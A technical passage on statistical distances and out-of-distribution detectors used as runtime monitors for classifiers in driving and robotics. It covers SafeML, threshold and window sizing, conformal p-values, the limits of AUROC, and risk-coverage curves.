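| Brightness x | F_P | F_Q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
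| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The largest gap is 0.2, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.2. The area consists of five strips, each 0.1 wide and 0.2 high, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, which is also how much brighter each frame became.

The two distances can differ on which of two batches is further from the training data. Suppose headlights dazzle the camera in the last frame of one operational batch, so that frame's brightness is 1.0 instead of 0.5. In the other batch, every frame is 0.15 brighter than its training counterpart.

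| Batch | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| One dazzled frame (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0) | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| All frames brighter (0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55) | 0.4 | 0.15 |

The evenly brightened batch is furthest from the training data in Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, while the batch with the dazzled frame is furthest in Wasserstein distance. The dazzled frame makes no difference to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which depends only on the order of the values and not on how extreme an outlier is.

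In Dowd's simulations with 50 values per sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Kuiper tests were the weakest at detecting a change in the average. When only the spread changed, the Kuiper and Wasserstein tests did better than Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling. Dowd's own statistic, which applies the Anderson-Darling weights to the Wasserstein area, did best when both the average and the spread changed.

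### Distances between histograms

Other distances compare the shares of the training data and the batch that fall in each of a set of bins. Let p_i be the share of the training data in bin i and q_i the share of the batch in that bin. In this invented example, the batch comes from an evening drive.

| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (p) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Batch (q) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

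Histogram intersection adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin, Σ min(p_i, q_i). Here it is 0.40 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.50, so the histograms overlap by half. Identical histograms give 1 and histograms with no bin in common give 0, so one minus the intersection can be used as a distance.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much less probable the batch's frames are under the training shares than under the batch's own shares, averaged on a logarithmic scale:

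KL(Q‖P) = Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

For the evening drive, the divergence is 0.76. Swapping the two histograms gives 0.55, so engineers have to state which direction they use. If the training data held no night frames, a single night frame in the batch would make the divergence infinite, while the histogram intersection would hardly change. Engineers commonly add a small constant to every bin to avoid the infinite value, but the result then depends on the constant.

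The Bhattacharyya distance, −ln Σ √(p_i q_i), is the same in both directions and stays finite as long as the histograms share at least one bin. For the evening drive it is 0.17.

None of these three measures depends on the order of the bins. Moving a share of the data from day to dusk counts the same as moving an equal share from day to night, if dusk and night started with equal shares. The Wasserstein distance would be larger for the move to night.

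### Changes in how features combine

A monitor that checks each feature separately can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose half the training frames are bright with high contrast, written (+1, +1), and half are dark with low contrast, (−1, −1). In a batch, half the frames are (+1, −1) and half are (−1, +1). Each feature still equals +1 half the time, so every distance described so far is zero when computed on brightness or contrast alone. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* gives the difficulty of estimating multivariate distribution functions as the main reason these tests are less common in higher dimensions.

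Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs. It uses a similarity function, or kernel, such as k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. With training inputs x and batch inputs y,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

In the example, with σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.51 within each set and 0.14 between the sets, so MMD² is about 0.75. If the width σ is far too large, all inputs look alike, and if it is far too small, no two inputs do.

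Exact MMD compares every pair of inputs, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of inputs. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to that number. They injected four kinds of shift into a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. At the stronger settings, the approximation detected 80.4% of the shifts, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. It was unreliable when the injection changed 0.57% of the data or less.

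A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each column raised an alarm every time, whether or not a shift had been injected. Pullu and colleagues traced the false alarms to columns that resembled identification numbers, whose values differed between the reference and current samples for reasons unrelated to the shift. A timestamp or odometer reading would cause the same problem in a car, because today's values are always outside the training range.

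As with single inputs, the result depends on how the data is represented. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shifts in several datasets and found that two-sample tests worked best when a pre-trained classifier had first reduced the data to fewer dimensions.

### SafeML: one comparison per class and feature

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos et al., 2020) proposes a runtime monitor that applies these distances to a classifier's inputs. During training, engineers store the distribution function of every feature for each class. In use, the monitor buffers inputs, groups them by predicted class and measures each group's distance from the stored distributions for that class. Depending on the distance, the system continues, collects more data or calls for help.

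The method started from an upper bound on the error of separating two overlapping classes. Aslansefat and colleagues put training data and operational data in place of the two classes. For Gaussian data with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the bound uses this form of the Bhattacharyya distance:

B = ⅛ (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁) + ½ ln( |S| / √(|Σ₁| |Σ₂|) ), where S = (Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2

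The first term is an eighth of the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means, and the second grows as the covariances diverge. The link to accuracy is loose because the bound limits the error in telling training data from operational data, which is a different task from the one the classifier performs.

Aslansefat and colleagues tested the link between distance and accuracy on artificial data with two features and two classes. On the XOR dataset, four of five classifiers had a minimum accuracy above 97% over ten rounds of testing, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance gave an estimate of 93% for each. The fifth, a linear classifier that cannot represent the XOR pattern, had a minimum accuracy of 51%, but its estimated accuracy was 77% using Kolmogorov-Smirnov and 90% using Anderson-Darling. The estimates were therefore most optimistic for the least accurate classifier, where an alarm was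 most needed.

They also tested the method on simulated network traffic that contained cyberattacks. As a window of 1,500 samples moved through one day's data, the average distance changed with the type of traffic. One type of attack had too few samples to produce a meaningful difference, and they suggest a shorter window for such cases. No single distance measure tracked accuracy best for every day's attacks.

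A sequel, *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, by Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, applied the method to photographs of 43 German road signs. Each image has 30 by 30 pixels in three colour channels, which gives 2,700 features. For each sign, the monitor compares the distribution of every feature in a buffer of 15 images with its distribution in the training images. To exclude chance differences, it resamples the data 1,000 times to estimate each distance's p-value, the probability of a distance at least as large if nothing has changed, and discards any distance with a p-value of 0.05 or more. About 135 of the 2,700 comparisons would still pass this filter by chance.

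The network recognised 435 of 450 test images of the 60 km/h sign. In the other 15, the largest differences from the training images were in the middle of the picture. This is encouraging, but nobody could assemble a buffer of misclassified images in service without knowing the correct labels. The team compared its accuracy estimates with the true accuracy for five safety-critical signs, and the Wasserstein estimate was closest for three of them. The team concedes that a monitor with a buffer may handle a sudden shift poorly when time is short.

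In service, the groups are based on predicted labels, which may be wrong. Suppose class A has feature values between 0 and 1, class B has values between 1 and 2, and the classifier separates them at 1. A sensor fault then adds 1 to every class A input. The classifier labels all of these inputs B, and their values match the training data for B, so the measured distance is zero even though every class A input is misclassified. Also checking the share of each predicted label could reveal the fault, because A would be missing from the predictions.

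### Choosing the sample size and the threshold

SafeML's documentation gives no universally safe buffer size or threshold and leaves both to experts on the application. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) proposed a procedure for choosing both values.

They set the buffer size by power analysis. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. They expressed the difference between training and test data as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation. For a t-test, which compares two means, the usual settings of 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate require about

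n = 15.7 / d²

samples per group. Halving the difference quadruples the number of samples. The largest requirement in their experiment was 91 samples, which at these settings would correspond to a d of about 0.42. They multiplied 91 by a safety factor of 1.3 and settled on 120, or four seconds at 30 frames per second. The answer depends on the choice of d, and the difference between training and test data isn't necessarily the difference at which a classifier begins to fail.

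The experiment took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where an autopilot drove in three styles:

| Style | Speed | Road signs | Distance to other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30% below the limit | Obeyed all | 5 m |
| Moderate | At the limit | Ignored half | 3 m |
| Dangerous | 30% above the limit | Ignored all | 0 m |

Farhad and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the resulting data. Misclassified examples were roughly three to five times as far from the training data as correctly classified ones by all four distance measures. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, which they chose for the rest of the experiment, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.083 for misclassified examples and 0.019 for correctly classified ones.

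The starting threshold is the mean distance of the misclassified examples from a random sample of the training data. The procedure then raises the threshold in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation. The table compares the starting thresholds with the nearest-neighbour classifier's distances for misclassified examples over the whole test set.

| Distance | Whole test set | Starting threshold |
|---|---|---|
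| Cramér-von Mises | 5,743 | 388 |
| Anderson-Darling | 35.4 | 9.6 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.083 | 0.087 |
| Wasserstein | 0.000143 | 0.000138 |

The first two probably differ so much between the columns because they are sums that grow with the number of samples. A threshold for either one applies only to the batch size engineers set it for.

Farhad and colleagues judged the thresholds on batches of 120 frames. They wanted an alarm when the classifier got all 120 wrong and no alarm when it got 96 right. For the moderate driver, raising the threshold produced a suitable balance between detections and false alarms with every distance except Kolmogorov-Smirnov. For the dangerous driver, the balance was much worse. Results were similar in two other simulated towns.

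This test leaves out batches that contain both correctly classified and misclassified examples. A classifier that errs on half its frames would be unacceptable in most vehicles, but its batches would probably lie closer to the training data than batches in which every example is misclassified. A threshold based only on misclassified examples could therefore miss many of these mixed batches.

For the road signs, their network was 99.73% accurate and made too few errors to study, so they left one sign out of the training data, which reduced accuracy to 97.5%. They then measured distances using values from the network's last layer. A suitable threshold on these distances completely separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones. Most of the errors involved the omitted sign, so the result is little evidence that the distances can also identify mistakes on familiar signs.

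*Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023), which is mainly about a continuous version of the SafeML score, replaced the t-test with a bootstrap. The bootstrap repeatedly draws groups of correctly classified and misclassified examples and looks for the group size at which the test accepts all the correct groups and rejects all the others. For the simulated driving data, this gave 140 samples, compared with 91 from the t-test before the safety factor raised that number to 120. For the road signs, the team used 50 samples.

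They also reduced each road-sign image to 11 features and averaged the features' distances. If only one feature shifts, the average rises by an eleventh as much as that feature's distance, which may not be enough to cross the threshold.

### How long the window should be

These sample sizes assume independent samples, but consecutive video frames are strongly correlated. If the correlation between successive frames is ρ and decays geometrically as the gap between frames grows, n frames estimate an average about as precisely as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent frames. With ρ = 0.9, 120 frames are equivalent to about six independent ones. Collecting the equivalent of 120 independent frames would take 76 seconds instead of four. Sampling frames further apart reduces the computation but doesn't shorten the collection time.

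A sliding window, which drops the oldest frame whenever a new one arrives, can raise an alarm before new conditions fill it. Suppose the old frames match the training data and the new ones have a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of D from it. After k new frames, a window of n frames has a distance of about (k/n)D. If the training sample is very large and the frames are independent, a distance above 1.36/√n is statistically significant at the 5% level. The window therefore reaches this limit after about

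k = 1.36 √n / D

new frames, provided that k is no larger than n. The table converts this to seconds at 30 frames per second.

| Window | Large shift (D = 0.4) | Small shift (D = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 frames | 1.2 s | Usually missed |
| 1,500 frames | 4.4 s | 18 s |

A short window reacts faster to a large shift, and a long one can detect shifts that the short one misses. Engineers can run both at once, but this gives them two sources of false alarms. Correlation between frames would make all these limits less reliable.

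### Statistical significance and the size of a shift

A significance test checks whether a distance is larger than chance would produce. One method pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and computes the p-value as the fraction of splits whose distance is at least as large as the observed one. For the ten brightness values above, the observed Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.2. Every split gives a distance at least that large, because the value 0.0 appears only once and so falls in only one group. The p-value is therefore 1, and the ten values provide no evidence of a shift.

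With more data, smaller distances become significant. Dowd notes that a consistent test will eventually detect any difference between two distribution functions, however small, if the samples are large enough. The 1.36/√n rule shows how quickly the limit falls:

| Batch size | Smallest significant Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 |
| 120 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 |

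Suppose brightness follows a normal distribution and rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation, perhaps because the camera's exposure changed slightly. The distance is then 0.004, which becomes statistically significant after about 116,000 independent frames, but stopping a car for so small a change would be unreasonable. A rise of half a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.20, fifty times as large, but this is usually not significant in a batch of 20 frames.

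Small batches can exceed a fixed distance limit by chance. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no shift. One detector used the population stability index, which adds the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions, with the usual limit of 0.2. It raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 samples, and on an average of 12.2 days with 150 samples, 1.6 with 200 and none with 300. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone gives each feature an expected index of about 9/n for a batch of n samples. For 50 samples, that is 0.18, already close to the limit.

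Repeated testing adds false alarms. A monitor that tests a new four-second batch at the 5% level performs 900 tests an hour and would raise about 45 false alarms an hour even if conditions never changed. A stricter level for each test reduces false alarms but makes real shifts harder to detect.

A monitor can account for both the size of a shift and chance by setting a tolerable distance and raising an alarm only when the data show that the true distance exceeds it. With the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and a large training sample, the monitor raises an alarm on a batch of n frames when the measured distance exceeds the tolerance plus 1.36/√n. If the tolerance is 0.1, the limit is 0.22 for 120 frames and 0.114 for 10,000. More data makes the decision more precise without making the monitor respond to ever smaller shifts.

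### A test that stores no training samples

Most of the methods above store either training samples or a distribution function for every feature. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, present a test that stores only a model of the training data. The model is a probabilistic circuit, a network that builds a complicated distribution from simple ones. Some nodes multiply the probabilities of separate groups of variables, and others take weighted averages. Each node gives the probability of its own part of the input.

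The test records these probabilities at m selected nodes, so every input becomes a list L(x) of m numbers. It averages the lists over the n inputs in a batch and measures the Euclidean distance from the average that the circuit predicts for training data:

d = ‖μ_P − (1/n) Σ L(x)‖

The structure of the circuit makes it possible to calculate μ_P exactly, along with the covariance matrix Σ_P of the lists. The alarm threshold follows from these without any calibration data:

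τ = √( tr(Σ_P)/n + (z/n) √(2 tr(Σ_P²)) )

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The threshold falls in proportion to 1/√n. Engineers need the training data to fit the circuit but can delete it afterwards. A distance of zero doesn't prove two distributions are identical, because different distributions can produce the same average list.

Bhumika K and colleagues tested the method on five tabular datasets. They fitted a circuit to one class at a time and treated each of the other classes as out-of-distribution. For comparison, they also tested MMD, using reference samples drawn from the circuit. The table shows the share of out-of-distribution batches detected and the share of in-distribution batches wrongly flagged.

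| Batch size | Circuit test: detected | MMD: detected | Circuit test: false alarms | MMD: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 68.1% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 97.9% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 17.8% | 80.7% |

Both tests were useless on single inputs but detected nearly all foreign batches of 100. False alarms rose with batch size on real data from the class on which the circuit was trained, because larger batches make small errors in the circuit's model of the training data statistically significant. On batches drawn from the circuit itself, the false-alarm rate stayed near 5% for MMD and at 6% to 7% for the circuit test at every batch size from 10 upwards.

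Images make this problem worse. The circuit test raised false alarms on 17.8% of familiar batches of 1,000 handwritten digits when the images were reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, and on 82.3% at the full 28 by 28 pixels. The method also accepts only variables with a limited set of values, so engineers would have to convert camera images or embeddings before using it.

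## Yes-or-no flags, graded scores and profiles of several scores

All the measurements described so far produce a number, which engineers turn into a yes-or-no flag by comparing it with a threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in most modern OOD detectors. Whatever evidence they use, they compute one score o(x) for an input x and raise a flag if it reaches the threshold τ, that is, if o(x) ≥ τ. Even a written rule usually has an underlying score. For a rule that checks whether an aircraft is inside its landing cone, the score is the aircraft's distance from the edge of the cone.

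### What the threshold discards

Suppose the camera-steered car flags every frame whose distance from the training data is at least 0.55. It passes frames at 0.05 and 0.54 and flags frames at 0.56 and 0.95. The flag discards the margin, which is how far the score lies from the threshold. A slightly dirtier lens could push the frame at 0.54 over the threshold, but is very unlikely to do so for the frame at 0.05.

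The flag also discards the trend. If the average distance in each of five successive minutes is 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, the car's conditions are becoming less familiar. If the same values come in reverse order, they are becoming more familiar. The flag stays off in both cases, although the car would have good reason to slow down in the first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, recommends monitoring for gradual degradation because rising uncertainty or more frequent human intervention can indicate shrinking safety margins even when no single event counts as a failure.

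Finally, a flag fixes one limit for every situation. A distance of 0.45 may be acceptable at walking pace in an empty car park and unacceptable on a motorway. If the camera supplier's software outputs the distance, the carmaker can apply a limit of 0.55 in the car park and 0.35 on the motorway. With only the flag, the carmaker can't apply the stricter limit, because a frame at 0.45 gets the same flag as one at 0.05.

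There may be no natural place for the threshold. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the problem to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Benchmarks usually count an image as OOD if its label is new, so a picture labelled "African bush elephant" can count as OOD for a network trained on "African elephant". Long, Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the degree of shift instead. They sorted images from a larger collection into eight levels by how far their content lay from ImageNet's, and tested detectors on each level. For most detectors, AUROC rose by roughly 40 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest. A detector's published AUROC therefore depends heavily on how many borderline images the benchmark contains.

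Dividing the foreign images into two groups, near and far, can still hide differences. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the same three scores did best in both groups. When they added a middle group, one of the three was the sole best score in that group, and a fourth score was also among the best in the far group.

### Three strengths of score

Graded scores differ in how much their values mean, and this determines which decisions they can support.

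| Strength | What a value means | Decisions it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | This frame is less familiar than that one | Which frames engineers should inspect first, or which 5% of a stored batch to discard |
| Stable unit | Only 1% of calibration frames were this far away | A limit with a known false-alarm rate, or a comparison of this week with last week |
| Probability of error | The network errs on 3% of frames like this one | Whether the risk of an error outweighs the cost of stopping |

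Many raw scores only rank inputs. A density model might score one frame 4,100 and another 4,300, which shows that the second is less likely but not whether either is unusual. Retraining the network may also change the scores, so that a limit set earlier no longer applies.

A calibration set can supply a stable unit. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study one such conversion. In its usual form, a new input with score s receives the value

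p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration examples. If 9 of 999 calibration frames score at least as high as the new frame, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. After retraining, engineers recompute the calibration scores, and 0.01 keeps its meaning. The dissimilarity index used in mapping also has a stable unit, the average distance between training sites. But neither unit measures harm. A harmless billboard and a dangerous patch of glare can both have p = 0.01.

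If the system can estimate its probability of error, it can compare the expected loss from continuing with the loss from stopping. Let p_e be the probability that the network errs on this frame, C_e the loss from an error and C_s the loss from a stop. Continuing has an expected loss of p_e · C_e, so the car should stop when p_e > C_s / C_e. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a stop on the motorway and 10 times as bad in the car park, the car should stop when p_e exceeds 0.1% on the motorway and 10% in the car park. Estimating p_e requires labelled examples as well as the distance from the training data.

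A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn in *OOD-RL-Bench* against treating disagreement among several models, or a network's error in reconstructing its input, as a calibrated probability. Even a correct probability that an input comes from outside the training conditions would not be the probability that the system makes an error on it.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that detecting foreign inputs and rejecting risky predictions call for different scores. The best possible score for separating foreign inputs from familiar ones is the ratio of their densities, p_ood(x) / p_id(x), which doesn't depend on the correct answer for x or on how harmful a wrong one would be. The best score for deciding which predictions to reject is the expected loss of the prediction at x. They also tested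 fourteen methods on photographs, each labelled by about fifty people. The methods' ranking at finding avoidable error, the part of the error that a perfect predictor would not make, had a correlation of 0.96 with their ranking at rejecting risky predictions. Its correlation with their ranking at detecting foreign images was only 0.18 when those images were similar to the familiar ones and 0.04 when they were very different. When the task was to estimate age from photographs of faces, the two correlations for foreign images were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, so the size of the mismatch varies with the task.

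### The case for flags

Flags are much easier to verify than probabilities. To check that a monitor interrupts fewer than 5% of successful trips, engineers can run it on 59 independent successful trips. If it never raises an alarm, they can be 95% confident, because a monitor that interrupts 5% of successful trips would stay silent on all 59 only 4.8% of the time. Engineers have to check a probability across its whole range. Among frames with a score of 0.1%, about one in a thousand should contain an error, and confirming this takes many thousands of labelled frames. They would then have to repeat the check at 1% and 10%.

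Unlike a distance of 0.48 on its own, a flag can also trigger a required response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires every monitored condition to have a signal, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and an authority responsible for resolving the event. People can then check afterwards whether the system did what it was supposed to do.

Designers can also set a flag's threshold to give a stated false-alarm rate. *OGAM* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that follow spoken or written commands. It tracks how much attention the control network gives each object in the scene and stops the robot when the pattern deviates for three seconds from that of successful runs. The designers sorted the deviation scores of successful runs and set the threshold for a nominal rate of 5% false stops. This target applies to the complete rule, including the three-second requirement, so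 it refers to the stops an operator would see.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) presents another robot monitor with a bounded false-alarm rate, and notes that the bound assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping calibration runs with new runs would not change the statistics. Moving the robot to a new kitchen breaks this assumption, even if the robot copes well there. The designers calibrate only on successful runs, so the bound does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

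The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected, as *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out. With 99 independent calibration runs and a target of 5%, about one calibration set in twenty would give an actual false-alarm rate above 9%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) offers a stricter procedure that keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability but makes the alarm less sensitive.

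A system can act on the yes-or-no flag and also record the graded score. Anyone who later wants to adjust the limit can then see how far the score was from it and how the score changed over time.

### What AUROC hides

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, which averages performance over all possible thresholds, but a car uses only one threshold at a time. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, show what this average can hide. They tested two existing detectors, ODIN and SNGP, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. They set each detector's threshold so that it falsely flagged 5% of familiar images, then counted how many images from three other datasets it missed.

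| Foreign images | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (varied objects) | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.974 | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 11.4% | 0.991 | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.899 | 50.9% | 0.991 | 5.0% |

ODIN missed half of the house numbers despite an AUROC of 0.899. With a threshold tailored to the house numbers, it would have missed 18.5% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 18.5%. Evaluators commonly allow a different threshold for each foreign collection, but in service nobody knows which kind of foreign image will come next, so a single threshold has to deal with all of them.

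Detectors that learn from examples of foreign images can fall even further short of expectations. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that an ImageNet detector missed 5.0% of foreign images in the usual evaluation and 35.3% in held-out foreign data. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 26.2% and 79.8%.

AUROC also doesn't measure how long a detector takes to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues trained a controller to land a simulated spacecraft and introduced nine kinds of fault, each a third of the way through a 500-step run. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.874, predicts the craft's next state and measures the prediction error. It took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm, counting runs without an alarm as 334. Its threshold was the highest score it had given to any held-out normal data, and most faulty states scored lower. A detector that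 summarised recent steps by features such as averages and slopes had an AUROC of 0.839 and took an average of 49 steps. The detectors set their thresholds by different rules, so the delays depend on those rules as well as on the scores. Speed alone is no better a criterion, since for the hardest fault the fastest detector had an AUROC of 0.470, slightly worse than chance.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a different measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so a lower value is better. Suppose one detector gives familiar images scores up to 0.10 and foreign images scores from 0.90 upwards, while another gives them scores up to 0.50 and from 0.51 upwards. Both have an AUROC of 1.0, but AUTC favours the first because it separates the images at any threshold between 0.10 and 0.90, whereas the second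 does so only between 0.50 and 0.51.

This advantage depends on the scale of the scores. Engineers could stretch the second detector's scores so that 0.50 became 0.10 and 0.51 became 0.90, which would improve its AUTC without adding any information. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and also note that AUTC rewards scores close to 0 and 1, which is undesirable if the score is supposed to be a probability. They recommend reporting misses and false alarms at one fixed threshold alongside AUTC.

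### Risk-coverage curves

Another way to judge a score is to ask how much of its work the system can keep doing at a tolerable error rate. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among the accepted inputs. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the risk of a model f with an acceptance rule g as

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

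where ℓ is the loss, here 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and g(x) is 1 for an accepted input and 0 for a rejected one. The denominator is the coverage. A risk-coverage curve plots the two against each other as the threshold changes. The eight frames used earlier to explain AUROC give the following values.

| Accept distances up to | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 25% |
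| 0.5 | 62.5% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 87.5% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 37.5% |

The AUROC on these frames was 0.8. The table shows that a car can use five frames in eight if its makers tolerate a risk of 20%, and three in eight if they tolerate no errors.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues applied this method to driving in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024). They used three networks that label every pixel of a street image as road, pedestrian, car and so on, all trained on Cityscapes, a set of images mostly from German cities. For each pixel, they computed the Mahalanobis distance between the network's output and the outputs for correctly labelled training pixels of the same class, and rejected pixels beyond a threshold. They measured risk as one minus the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both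 the network and the human annotators assign to a class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it.

The team then set two hypothetical requirements, risk of at most 15% and coverage of at least 50%. The table shows the results for the network that did best outside Cityscapes.

| Images | AUROC | Risk without rejection | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation set | 0.88 | 19% | 98.7% |
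| KITTI-360, validation set (Karlsruhe) | 0.79 | 25% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 0.69 | 31% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 0.73 | 43% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 0.69 | 43% | 0.07% |

In the Karlsruhe images, rejecting a few per cent of the pixels reduced the risk from 25% to 15%. The A2D2 and Israeli images have the same AUROC, but the network could keep 43% of the pixels in the A2D2 images and almost none in the Israeli ones. The American images have a higher AUROC than A2D2 but far lower coverage (the share of pixels kept). AUROC measures only how well the distance orders the pixels, while the achievable coverage also depends on how many errors there are to remove.

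Henriksson and colleagues use a yes-or-no flag, counting a dataset as in-distribution if some threshold satisfies both requirements. A2D2 and BDD100K both fail, but A2D2 would pass if the permitted risk rose from 15% to 15.24%, while BDD100K would need 28.59%. The flag doesn't show this difference, which would help an engineer decide where to improve the system.

The results are probably optimistic, because the team varied the threshold separately for each image, between the smallest and largest distance in it, and concedes that this is infeasible on the road. Differences in camera angle and labelling rules also affected the scores, so not all of the decline comes from unfamiliar streets. Another weakness is that coverage counts all pixels equally, so a monitor could reject every pixel of a distant pedestrian and lose hardly any coverage.

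A stricter threshold can increase risk. On several of the datasets, the risk for one network rose as the threshold tightened, because the monitor was removing more correct pixels than incorrect ones. The curve shows this rise, which would be a good reason not to use the score.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which brings back some of the problems of AUROC. If the network errs on the single most familiar frame, the risk is 100% at the lowest coverage, and this one error weighs heavily on the total. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore divides the accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones. The resulting area is

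AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

where a is the model's accuracy and AUROC measures how well the score separates errors from correct answers. It is the average share of inputs on which the system errs without raising a flag. With an AUROC of 0.8, it is 0.117 for a model with 62.5% accuracy and 0.002 for one with 99%. This makes it a better basis than AUROC for comparing whole systems, but it still averages over thresholds that nobody would use.

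### When one number is too few

A graded score can still fail to show what has changed. Jaziri and colleagues compared familiar CIFAR-10 images with five kinds of foreign image: mirrored photographs, photographs with a black patch, photographs with small perturbations designed to mislead the network, butterflies, and handwritten digits. Several detectors separated the foreign images from the familiar ones fairly well, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. A small classifier trained on labelled examples, using only a Mahalanobis distance, identified the kind of shift correctly about half the time.

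They also prove that a score can fail to distinguish different distributions, no matter how much data there is. Suppose a tenth of the training frames have a distance of exactly 0.3, and half of these show light fog and the other half dusk. The proof constructs two new distributions as follows.

- For Q₁, multiply the weight of the foggy frames by some λ between 0 and 1, then rescale both groups so that frames at 0.3 still make up a tenth of the total. With λ = ½, a third of these frames are foggy and two thirds show dusk.
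- For Q₂, do the same to the dusk frames. Now two thirds are foggy and a third show dusk.

All other frames stay as they were. Q₁, Q₂ and the training distribution P are different, but every distance is equally common in all three. Any alarm based only on the distance therefore sounds equally often under each, so its detection rate for Q₁ or Q₂ equals its false-alarm rate. The construction works for any score that gives different inputs the same value often enough.

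A method called DISC replaces the single score with a profile. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from familiar images. DISC adds noise to an image at 10 or 20 levels, uses the model to remove it, and compares each result with the original. The comparisons cover individual pixels, local structure, perceived similarity, texture and several other properties. The profile is the full list of resulting numbers.

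The team tested whether this list reveals the kind of shift, using five kinds for each training set. One test used an algorithm that grouped the images without labels, and the other used a small network trained on labelled examples of each kind. Guessing would be right about a fifth of the time.

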